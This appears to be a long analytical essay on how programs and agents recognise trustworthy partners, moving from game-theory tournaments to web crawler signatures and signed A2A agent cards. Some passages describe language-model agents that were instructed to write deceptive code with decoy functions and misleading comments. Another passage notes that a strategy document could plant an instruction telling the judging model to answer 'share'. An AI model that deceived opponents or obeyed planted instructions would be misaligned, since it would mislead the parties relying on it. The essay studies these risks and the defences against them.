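A round-robin contest shows the same weakness. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered 176 strategies from the library and repeated the contest 50,000 times. CollectiveStrategy outscored its opponent in about 160 of its 175 matches, but none of the strategies with the highest total scores was among the 15 with the most wins. The highest scorer won only about 48 matches and did well by cooperating with most of the field, while CollectiveStrategy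 often won matches in which both sides scored badly.

Knight and colleagues suggest that a strategy able to see the population's make-up could cooperate widely while rare, then switch to a handshake once it reached a critical size. The clones of 2020 tried something similar, using the round number as a poor proxy for their share of the pool.

The study offers much less evidence about impostors. Knight and colleagues describe no strategy written to copy another's handshake and exploit it, though some strategies gained cooperation without such copying. CollectiveStrategy cooperates with Handshake because the two share an opening, but Handshake then cooperates too and gains no advantage. Fortress3 and Fortress4 open in a way that TF2 accepts, and they also cooperate. Prober 4 reached cooperation with TF1 after about 20 turns.

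The two handshake strategies have simple enough rules that we can calculate how an impostor would have done. Suppose it cooperates on the first turn and defects on the second, as both strategies require, then keeps defecting. Assume a match lasts 200 turns, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Residents | Two residents score, each | Impostor scores against a resident | Chance that one impostor takes over a population of 14 |
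|---|---|---|---|
| CollectiveStrategy | 598 | 206 | About 0.01% |
| Handshake | 598 | 994 | About 46% |

The impostor scores 5 points against CollectiveStrategy on the third turn, after which CollectiveStrategy defects for the rest of the match. Handshake never checks again after the opening, so the impostor scores 5 points on each of the remaining 198 turns. The impostor's chance of taking over is more than twice the average for the best invader in the study. Handshake's rating of 98 per cent therefore reflects how few strategies in the library exploited its signal, and a rival who had read its code could have entered one that did.

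CollectiveStrategy's continued checking would not have protected it from the mimics of 2001, because such a mimic would never defect against a member. Every population in the study contained only two strategies, so the mimic would also have had no outsiders to gain from. It would have scored exactly as the members did and had the neutral 7 per cent chance of taking over.

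## Checks on what a program will do

Mimics passed the checks described so far by keeping an opening, a phrase or most of a template while changing their later moves. A player who wants to exclude mimics can ignore these features and test how the opponent will play.

### What a planted phrase cannot change

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes this difference with two terms from logic. An intensional strategy, such as a label check, reacts to features of the opponent's text that have no effect on behaviour, like keywords, style or a flattering name. An extensional strategy, such as a pure behaviour check, treats two opponents alike whenever they behave alike.

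The formal definition uses a table of decisions, in which each strategy has a row for how it treats the others and a column for how they treat it. Two strategies are equivalent if their rows and columns both match, and a strategy is extensional if it treats equivalent opponents the same. Read literally, this definition makes every strategy extensional, because an opponent's column includes the decision of the strategy being tested, so two opponents that it treats differently are never equivalent. Comparing only the rows seems to do what Glass intended.

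Computers skip comments, so adding the comment "Neo: I know Kung Fu." to a program doesn't change its moves in any situation. A check that depends only on those moves must therefore give both versions the same result. The exception is a program that reads its own text, because the comment might change how it plays, but the result would still depend only on its play.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that a label can achieve little when it does not restrict play. A player has "undetectable deviations" if they can replace any program they might submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move they prefer. If both players have undetectable deviations, stable pairs of programs can produce only the outcomes that were stable in the original game. In a one-turn prisoner's dilemma,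 the only such outcome is mutual defection.

Suppose two programs cooperate because each finds the right signal in the other. Either author could submit a program that carries the same signal but defects, and score 5 instead of 3, so the pair is not stable. A verification phrase has this weakness because anyone can add it to any code.

A behaviour check can also test the wrong behaviour. The mimics of 2001 cooperated with members, so they would have passed any test of how they treated a member. To catch them, the clique would have had to test how they treated outsiders.

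### Proving that the opponent cooperates

The most rigorous check on what a program will do is a mathematical proof. FairBot, which Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and others described in 2014, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It looks for the proof in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can express statements about programs by encoding the programs as numbers. If the system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when its opponent will too.

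Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which depends on what the other can prove, and so on. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that both searches for a proof succeed. According to the theorem, for any statement P, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

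Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each bot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so P would be true. This argument relies only on the code of the two programs, so it can be formalized in the proof system. The system therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true", and by Löb's theorem it also proves P, so both bots find the proofs they need and cooperate.

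The theorem itself has a short proof, which starts from the assumption that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true":

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove "if L is provable, then P is true". It can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof of L. Together these give a proof of P.
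3. So if L is provable, P is provable, and by the starting assumption P is true.
4. Step 3 establishes "if L is provable, then P is true", which is L. The system has therefore proved L, and by step 3 it can prove P.

The two programs do not need to have the same text, so FairBot can cooperate with a FairBot that someone else wrote from scratch.

A real program cannot search forever for a proof, so Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell (2022) studied a version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which considers only proofs up to some length k. They showed that two copies of it still cooperate if k is large enough. CupodBot instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. The table gives each bot's move, as Duclaux and colleagues report it for large k.

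| | Against a bot that always cooperates | Against a bot that always defects | Against its own copy | When the two meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| CupodBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

CupodBot defects against its own copy, even though it looks like the friendlier program. The same reasoning from Löb's theorem applies, but here "both defect" is the statement that is true if it is provable.

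The result in the last column was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa. Their formal system treats the two words alike, so the swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. If both bots made the same move against each other, the swap would have to change that move but leave the pairing the same, which is impossible. One bot must therefore defect while the other cooperates, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it cannot be exploited.

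### What proof costs

The number of possible proofs grows very quickly with their length. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that running the search is impractical, so they proved how the programs would behave instead. The proofs run to about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. AI agents wrote most of them, but Lean's checker verified every theorem. Glass adds that proof-based cooperation has worked only for programs written in a small, purpose-built logical language, and considers it hopeless to verify an arbitrary program from a hostile author.

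A bot that relies on proof can also fail to identify a cooperative opponent. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none, so it cooperates with DupocBot. But to verify this, DupocBot must prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols will fail. Whether such a short proof exists is tied to an unsolved problem about how long a system's proof of its own consistency must be. If none exists, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

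FairBot also misses points it could gain by defecting against programs that cooperate with everyone. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this by also requiring a proof that the opponent defects against a bot that always defects. When the opponent itself relies on proofs, this again means showing that the opponent's search for a proof fails. Peano arithmetic cannot show that without assuming its own consistency, so PrudentBot needs a stronger system for this second proof.

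Programs that could carry out these proofs would do well in an evolving population. Duclaux and colleagues applied a form of the replicator dynamic to eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and bots that always cooperated or always defected. In their main analysis, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Sometimes DupocBot was the only survivor, but it usually survived alongside the bot that always cooperated and one other bot.

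DupocBot and an unconditional cooperator score the same once the defectors have died out, so nothing prevents DupocBot's share from drifting downwards. With the payoffs in that study (3, 2, 0 and −1), a bot that always defects does better than the residents if fewer than a third of them are DupocBots and the rest always cooperate. A population can therefore lose its protection against defectors while none are present.

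Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs that had only partial information about their opponents. Some received clues based on similarities in programs' behaviour, and others received clues based on similarities in their code. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced a suitable partner. With behavioural clues and a required confidence of 80 per cent, there was only defection when the clues removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but full cooperation became possible at 48 per cent.

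When the required confidence was 50 per cent, behavioural clues had to remove 14 per cent of the uncertainty, while clues from the code had to remove only 7 per cent. This does not show that comparing text is the better defence, because the eight programs were fixed and none copied another's text while behaving differently. A mimic like Multicore's would have had code very similar to a clone's but played differently.

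### Running the opponent's program

A simpler way to predict a program's move is to run it, but this fails when both programs do it. Bot A runs bot B, B's code runs a new copy of A, that copy runs B again, and neither bot ever makes a move.

Some players in the visible-source contest that LessWrong held in 2013 planned to stop the regress of simulations with a counter. A bot gave its opponent a copy of itself with a lower count, and a copy whose count had run out cooperated. But an opponent could detect from the change that it was being simulated. According to the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, a contestant called BloodyShrimp wrote a program that recorded the size of the opponent's code and defected if the size changed. The program got some opponents to cooperate while it defected, but mostly not the ones BloodyShrimp had targeted.

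Caspar Oesterheld's repair, published in 2019, uses chance in place of a counter. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it runs the opponent against an exact copy of itself and makes the move the opponent made. When two such programs meet, every chain of simulations eventually reaches a copy that cooperates without simulating anything. Each program back up the chain copies that move, so both programs cooperate. If ε is 5 per cent, a chain contains 20 runs on average, and about one chain in 100 has more than 90.

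The outright cooperation gives opponents something to exploit, but not much. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability q, independently each time someone runs it. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Under the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the opponent averages

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

If ε is at most one third, the opponent's average score rises with q and reaches 3 when q is 1, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. When ε is 5 per cent, a bot that always defects averages 1.2 points, and one that chooses by coin toss averages about 2.3.

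A single simulation is weak evidence of how a random player will act, since it may cooperate in the test and defect in the game. A commenter on the 2013 results suggested running each opponent ten times and going with the majority. This would help against random players, but if two bots both used it, each run would start ten more. Even if each copy had a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without running any simulations, the simulations would multiply without end about 95 per cent of the time.

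In a repeated game of known length, a bot can avoid the regress by simulating only later turns, because every chain of simulations then ends at the last turn. It can also use the simulations to deter its opponent from defecting at the end. Suppose a bot checks, with three turns left, whether its opponent plans to defect on the last turn and, if so, defects on all three. The opponent then scores at most 3 points over those turns, when it could have scored 9 by cooperating.

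Simulation also means running code an opponent wrote. In the Darwin Game of 2020, AbstractSpyTreeBot ran its opponents' programs to predict their moves. When it ran MeasureBot, MeasureBot's code altered AbstractSpyTreeBot. A proof search that only reads the opponent's code avoids this risk.

### The tournaments of 2013 and 2014

The 2013 contest is the best-known practical test of these methods. Its 21 programs could read and run each other's code, and each pair played a single turn. The top three, which played at random without using the opponent's code, scored 39, 38 and 36. Glass concludes that attempts to analyse opponents failed thoroughly.

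But that conclusion rests on one run in which luck strongly affected the scores. Three of the programs were identical bots that always cooperated, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. A commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* ran the contest another 100 times and got a different order. The table gives the four highest averages, followed by the other two programs from the original top three.

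| Author | Published score | Average over 100 runs | How the program played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 | Cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators |
| selbram | 34 | 36.2 | Tested opponents by simulation, but defected in every published game |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 35.0 | At random, with an 80% chance of defecting |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.4 | Simulated opponents and watched for changes in their size |
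| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.5 | At random, with even odds |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.0 | At random, with even odds |

The top two programs defected almost all the time, so the new order doesn't show that analysis led to cooperation. selbram had expected to meet many more programs that simulated their opponents, and to cooperate with them. But many entrants wrote simple programs, perhaps because the contest used Scheme, a programming language few of them knew well.

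Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting, to trap programs that ran it more than once. A program that exceeded the time limit scored 0 instead of the 1 point it would have got from mutual defection.

At least one entrant relied on keywords even though the opponent's full code was available. SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot cooperated with selbram's program because its code contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with a plain defector, because the defector's code would not have contained "quine", "eval" or "thread". It came last in the published run and had the lowest average in the repeats. Another entrant, whose bot tried to recognise itself, invited players in any future contest to add the word "LightninRoy" to their code.

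selbram's program may have fooled a behaviour check as well. HonoreDB's entry tried to weed out programs that cooperated with a disguised defector, and otherwise imitated what the opponent did in simulation. It cooperated with selbram's program, which defected. HonoreDB was not sure whether this was luck. One possible explanation is that selbram's program tested whether its opponent could reproduce its own text exactly, and so behaved differently in the simulation than in the game.

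Duclaux and colleagues note that if a tester sees only how a program responds to certain inputs, the program's author can change what it does on all the others without being noticed. Tests deter cheating only if the program cannot tell them apart from real play. For example, a simulation set in round 10 would not have shown what the payloads of the 2020 clones would do after round 90.

According to Glass, the organisers of a 2014 follow-up contest provided a built-in function that simulated the opponent's program in a protected environment. Entrants no longer had to write their own simulators, and the protection made the kind of sabotage MeasureBot later used much harder. A program could still behave differently in a simulation than in a game.

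### Asking a language model

A language model can read a program and predict what it will do without proving anything or running the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this by asking models to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate on all ten turns against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers then ran the strategies to find the correct answers.

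The models received three versions of the code: the original, one without comments or informative class names, and one that also had meaningless strings in place of function and variable names. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored as follows.

| Version of the code | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% |
| Comments and class names removed | 88.0% |
| All names scrambled as well | 84.2% |

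o4-mini did almost as well without the labels, which suggests that it was following the logic of the programs. But the study did not test false labels, and a model that can manage without comments might still be misled by one that misdescribes the code.

The question was also easier than the one a clique has to answer. A strategy counted as cooperative if it cooperated for ten turns with an opponent that never defected. The mimics of 2001 would have passed, and a program that cooperated for ten turns and then defected would have too. Even on this question, o4-mini was wrong about roughly 30 of the 239 original programs, and the models as a group did worse on strategies that involved chance.

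### Programs written to deceive

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the language model Kimi-K2 write the programs under three sets of instructions. Payoff maximisers were told only to score as much as they could. Cooperative maximisers were also told not to deceive or harm the opponent, while deceptive maximisers were told they could mislead it through the logic or presentation of their code. Each match lasted ten rounds, and between rounds the agents could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own.

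Another model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics. Only the deceptive agents often used feints, meaning programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. The feints helped little, since these agents did not score substantially more than their opponents.

The only deceptive program that the researchers print in full is less deceptive than the agent had planned. The agent was playing the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and gain by taking coins of either colour, but taking a coin of the opponent's colour hurts the opponent. It planned to simulate the opponent's next move and hide this with an unused function called "naive_greedy_move" and a comment calling the code a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". Neither appears in the finished program, which simulates the move openly.

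The comment is probably missing because the prompt for turning the plan into code asked for only the function, without comments. The experiment therefore discouraged one of the simplest ways to mislead a reader. GPT-4o also saw the agents' written plans, which the opponents did not see, so it may have counted some feints that existed mainly in the plan.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and afterwards relied more on the history of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler and converged on variants of tit for tat.

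Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate how a population of the three types would evolve. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, and which type won depended on the starting shares.

In a smaller test of recognition by text, the researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write pairs of programs that would cooperate with similar code without requiring an exact match. The prompt suggested methods such as counting how often words like "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appeared. Although the model wrote the programs in each pair separately, they cooperated on 85.5 per cent of moves. But every program was supposed to look for a similar partner, and the test included no impostors, which could fool a word count by adding words.

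### Strategies written in prose

Glass replaced the programs with short documents in ordinary language. In each encounter, one player has 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the strategy of the player with the units requires. Every strategy plays every other, and itself, in both roles.

| Strategy | Shares with | Total score |
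|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone that would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, except those that are too generous | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone that would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Strategies that return cooperation | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Strategies whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
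| Intelligence | Strategies whose decisions depend on the recipient | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.43 |

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both examine how a player treats third parties, as the clique of 2001 would have needed to. Each shares with Mirror but takes from the other. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish players. Chivalry counts this as an attack on an innocent player, so it takes from the coalition. Two strategies that check behaviour can therefore reject each other even when both documents describe their strategies accurately.

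Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions behind the table. When Glass repeated them with other models, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78. Sol and Fable agreed with each other on 76. The five disputed decisions were borderline, mostly about how a strategy treated others.

Models can agree on an answer even when more than one is correct. When Mirror meets its own copy, each shares if the other does, so the rule is satisfied whether both share or both take. Löb's theorem resolves the same circularity for FairBot. Here the language model resolved it in favour of sharing, which Glass defends as what the strategy's author most likely intended. Cooperation therefore depends partly on how the model reads the author's intentions, and an author could write a document to influence that reading.

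Nobody was allowed to try this in Glass's tournaments. The rules banned collusion, which Glass describes as effectively a ban on secret handshakes. None of the nine documents misrepresents its own rule. Glass assumes that strategies are "legible with certainty" and acknowledges that noisy or misleading documents would change the game.

The scores allow an estimate of how convincing a false document would have to be. Over two encounters, one in each role, a player scores 6.87 if both share, 7.55 if it takes while the other shares, and 4.11 if both take. A strategy that pretended to share but took would score 0.68 more than by sharing honestly when believed, and 2.76 less when not. To gain overall, it would have to fool more than 80 per cent of the players that would have shared with an honest version. With the traditional prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the threshold would be only half.

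Some evidence suggests that wording alone can affect how a model handles a document. Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked eight decisions involving Chivalry's text, which Glass considered harmless, so another model made them. The prompts contained both players' documents alongside the judging model's instructions, so a player could have added a sentence telling the model to answer "share". Neither study tested such instructions.

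Players have a partial defence when strategies are submitted as code. Because o4-mini did as well without comments and class names as with them, a player could delete both before asking a model to read an opponent's program. This would remove false comments with almost no loss of accuracy, but it would leave misleading code such as decoy functions. The method does not work for strategies written in prose, because the model has only the author's words to judge.

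## Trust signals between deployed agents

Agents on the internet can seldom read or run each other's code, so they rely mostly on labels. One of the simplest is the user-agent string, text that a program sends with each request to a website to identify itself. A web crawler, which collects pages automatically, puts its name there, and the site checks the name against a list of crawlers to admit or block.

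The name a crawler sends is a weaker signal than the Neo line of 2020. The two partners kept their phrases private until the game began, whereas crawler operators publish their crawlers' names so that sites can recognise them. Any program can send a published name, and it can send a different one with every request.

### The dispute over Perplexity's crawlers

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI company whose product answers questions using web pages, of hiding its crawlers. Cloudflare carries traffic for websites and sells them tools for blocking bots. Some of its customers had blocked both of Perplexity's declared crawlers and complained that Perplexity could still reach their content.

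Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test on newly bought domains that no search engine had indexed. Each site's robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may visit, barred all bots. Cloudflare also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers by name. Perplexity still described the sites' contents in detail when Cloudflare's staff asked about them. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped.

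Cloudflare also reported that blocking Perplexity's declared crawler led to requests with the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. These came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and the addresses changed in response to blocks. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name.

Perplexity denied the accusation. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes the company's claim that Cloudflare had mistaken unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service, for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which would be at most 1.5 per cent of the disputed traffic. It also argued that it fetched pages because users had asked for them. Roger Montti reports its further argument that Cloudflare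 could not tell helpful assistants from harmful bots.

The BrowserBase explanation might account for the daily count, which depends on a fingerprinting method that Cloudflare describes only in general terms. It doesn't explain how Perplexity was able to describe the new domains. The point about users doesn't fully explain this either, because one of the two crawlers Cloudflare had blocked was Perplexity-User, whose name suggests that it acts for users. Cloudflare's evidence from the test domains therefore seems stronger than its traffic figures, though the company has a commercial interest in the subject. The user-agent string doesn't show who sent the requests, because real Chrome browsers send the same one.

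If Cloudflare is right, Perplexity's crawler gained by dropping its label, whereas a mimic gains by copying one. Unlike the clones of 2020, which treated a bot without their signal worse, many websites treat an unlabelled request better because it looks like a human visitor. A label that nobody can forge would protect Perplexity's name from impostors, but it would not make Perplexity's own crawlers display the label.

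### How a signature works

A digital signature lets an agent prove that it holds a secret without revealing the secret. The procedure for a signed web request looks roughly like this:

1. The agent's operator generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key somewhere that sites already associate with the operator, such as its own web domain.
2. The agent writes a short message stating what it wants, from which site, and at what time.
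3. The agent hashes the message and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature, which it sends along with the request.
4. The site hashes the message it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

A example with very small numbers shows the arithmetic of RSA, a widely known scheme. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the message is 5. The agent raises 5 to the 7th power, giving 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. To check the signature, the site raises 14 to the 3rd power, giving 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the hash.

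If an impostor copies the signature 14 onto a message whose hash is 6, the check fails because the site's calculation still gives 5. To sign the new message, the impostor needs the private key, 7, which is easy to calculate here from the factors of 33, 3 and 11. Real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor with today's computers. Real schemes also pad the hash to block shortcuts that this toy version allows.

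Anyone who sees a verification phrase once can reuse it with any program, but they can reuse a signature only with the message it signed.

Reusing the same message can still do harm, for example if it orders a payment. Security engineers call this a replay. One common defence is for the site to send a challenge, a random number it has never used before, which the agent includes in the message it signs. An old signature then fails because it covers an old number. This adds an exchange of messages before each request.

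The second defence is to put an expiry time in the signed message. This needs no extra exchange, but a copied request stays valid until it expires. A site can prevent such reuse by storing the signatures it has already accepted. At 1,000 requests a second and an expiry time of one minute, it would have to store about 60,000 signatures.

The signed message should also name the site it is for. Otherwise, a dishonest site could pass on a bank's challenge as its own, collect the agent's signature and use it to log in at the bank. If the message names the dishonest site, the bank will reject it.

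Many agents currently use a much weaker credential, an API key or bearer token, which is a string that gives access to a service. According to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such keys do not prove identity because they work for anyone who obtains them. Operators also often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An API key is harder to guess than a crawler's name, but as with a verification phrase, the holder reveals it by using it.

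| Signal | What someone who intercepts it can do |
|---|---|
| User-agent string | Use it in any request |
| API key or bearer token | Use it in any request the key allows, until the key expires or the service cancels it |
| Signature with an expiry time | Repeat the same request until it expires, unless the site remembers it |
| Signature over a fresh challenge | Nothing once the site has accepted it |

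### Why a tournament bot could not keep a key

A bot in the 2020 Darwin Game could not have kept a signing key private, because its program would have had to contain the key and every opponent could fetch and read that program. Disguising the key would have helped little, because an opponent could have run the bot's signing function without understanding it. If all members of a clique had shared one key, an impostor could have taken it from the member it was playing.

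In 2001 the code was hidden, so a key would have been safe, but bots could communicate only through their moves. Each move was a number from 0 to 5, which carries at most about 2.6 bits of information. A typical modern signature has 512 bits, so sending one would have taken 199 turns, more than the 102 turns in a pairing.

The students could have used a shorter method based on a shared secret. Each member would play three random numbers as a challenge, then three numbers calculated from the opponent's challenge and a secret stored in every member's program. A bot without the secret would pass one time in 216, even if its author had seen many earlier exchanges. Each member would lose about 9 of a possible 255 points over the six turns, compared with 3.5 for the 2-0-2 signal. But the method would not have stopped the three mimics, whose authors belonged to the clique and would have known the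 secret.

### Programs signed by an organiser

Signatures could have worked in the 2020 contest if the private key had stayed outside the bots. lsusr, who received every entry, could have inspected each clone and signed the text of those that kept the clique's agreement. Each clone's author would then have added the signature to the program as a comment. Every clone would have carried lsusr's public key, removed the signature line from its opponent's text, and used the key to check the signature against the remaining text.

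An opponent who read all of this still could not have forged anything. A copied signature would have failed on any other program, because it covers the whole text of the program it was made for. An opponent could have copied an entire signed program, but the copy would have played as the original did.

The check would have had to cover the exact characters that Python runs. If it had tidied up the text first, as the clone check did, two programs that behaved differently could have matched the same signature. Multicore's control character exploited this kind of difference. The signature cannot cover its own line, so the check would also have had to reject anything on that line other than a comment in a fixed format.

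The inspection would have been the weakest part. Vanilla_cabs's checking tool accepted Multicore's mimic, so an organiser who relied on that tool would have signed it. lsusr also made mistakes when judging programs, as with the disqualification of AbstractSpyTreeBot. An organiser from inside the clique might have been worse, because in 2001 the clique's organiser was one of the traitors and could have signed his own mimic.

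A signed program is useful only if the checker knows that the signed text is what will run. The game engine guaranteed this in 2020, but an agent on the internet runs on its operator's machines, where other agents cannot see it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a set of rules for communication between agents, makes it a principle that agents work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work.

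Within one organisation, software can partly fill this gap. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) mentions SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SPIRE, an implementation of it that can check facts about a program when issuing an identity. An outside client still has to trust the organisation that runs the check.

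### Signed requests on the web

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on signatures for crawlers and other web bots. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, says that user-agent strings, lists of permitted addresses and shared API keys all have "significant limitations". The group plans to standardise ways for a bot to prove which company or product it belongs to. These methods would cover search crawlers, crawlers that collect AI training data, and agents that visit sites for a user.

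The charter also excludes work on agent-to-agent interfaces, on identifying the user behind an agent, and on tracking the reputation of particular bots. It further excludes methods for distinguishing non-participating bots from visitors that are not bots. The conduct Cloudflare alleged falls under this last exclusion, because a crawler that poses as Chrome would not sign.

A valid signature from Perplexity's key on a disputed request would have been strong evidence that Perplexity sent it. A missing signature would not have shown who sent the request, because Perplexity could have left some of its own requests unsigned.

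Work on the standard has been slow. The IETF approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025, with two technical specifications due in April 2026 and an operational guide due in August. According to slides for the IETF's 124th meeting, the group's first session showed no clear view of the scope, so the group planned to write down its requirements before designing anything. In April 2026, the draft *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (2026) was still meant to inform discussion of the scope. In early September, the group's page listed no documents beside any of the three deadlines.

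Some operators had started using the proposed signing method before the standard was finished. Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests this way.

### Signed agent cards

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol covers the exchanges between agents that the IETF group leaves out. Google launched it in April 2025 and then donated it to the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project, says version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026.

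An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured file that lists its identity, its skills and the address where other agents can send it work. An impostor can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that work meant for the trusted agent goes to the impostor. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes this attack and explains how a signature exposes it.

The signer puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and unnecessary spaces removed, and signs the result. The signature comes with the key's name and a web address where clients can find the public key. A client puts the card into the same standard form and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the address the card gives for receiving work, the check fails.

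Like the clone check, this procedure alters the text before checking it, but it is much safer. Programs that read JSON, the file format used here, are meant to ignore the order of the fields and the spaces between them, so the standard form removes only differences that should not matter.

An impostor can also sign the altered card with its own key and give the address of its own public key, so that the signature is valid. A client can reject the card only if it already knows which keys belong to the organisation it wants to deal with. Ghumare notes that signing protects a card's integrity but does not establish identity, and that the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes signed cards as providing "cryptographic identity verification", which is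 true only for clients that have made that decision well.

The impostor could also delete the signature. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from a software vendor, signing cards is optional under the specification, and clients should verify signatures when they are present. Verification gives little protection to a client that also accepts unsigned cards. The signature-checking function in A2A's Python toolkit treats a missing signature as an error, but this helps only clients that call the function.

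A signed card also does not prove who is presenting it. Anyone can download the card and present an unaltered copy, and the signature will pass. A draft submitted to the IETF in February 2026 describes a remedy called key binding. The card contains a public key, and whoever presents the card must prove that they hold the matching private key. The draft has since expired without becoming a standard.

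### NIST's work on agent identity

Booth and colleagues wrote their paper for a NIST centre, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, to collect advice on a possible project. It mostly lists standards to consider and questions to answer, including how an agent can prove its authority to take a particular action, how to link its identity to a human's, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

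The project will begin with agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues may later study outside agents from untrusted sources, the case most like a tournament, where a bot meets unfamiliar bots whose developers may want to deceive it.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The centre has since released a summary of them, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still lists a draft project description as a future step. The page uses SI, short for "super intelligence", in place of AI.

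### When a trusted agent misbehaves

A valid signature shows which key was used, but not whether the key's owner will behave well, which was the main problem in both Darwin Games. Multicore and the programmers who wrote the 2001 mimics would all have received valid keys, because they belonged to the cliques they betrayed.

Signatures make it easier to hold an agent accountable later. Under the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an agent that defects against a cooperative partner gains 2 points once. If other agents recognise its key and defect against it from then on, it scores 1 instead of 3 in every later meeting. It therefore gains overall only if it expects, on average, fewer than one further meeting. An agent that can get a new key that strangers trust immediately avoids these later losses.

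The Darwin Game had no such deterrent because its bots had no memory of earlier pairings. Cloudflare, however, removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the traffic it attributed to Perplexity. Such a penalty can be unfair if the accuser blames the wrong party, as Perplexity said Cloudflare had done.

Contracts add another deterrent, since a company that breaks one may have to pay damages. A signed request is useful evidence in such a dispute because anyone with the public key can check the signature. An API key is weaker evidence because the service may also know the key and could have written the request itself. NIST warns that people who share their credentials with agents lose this accountability, because the records no longer show whether the person or the agent acted.

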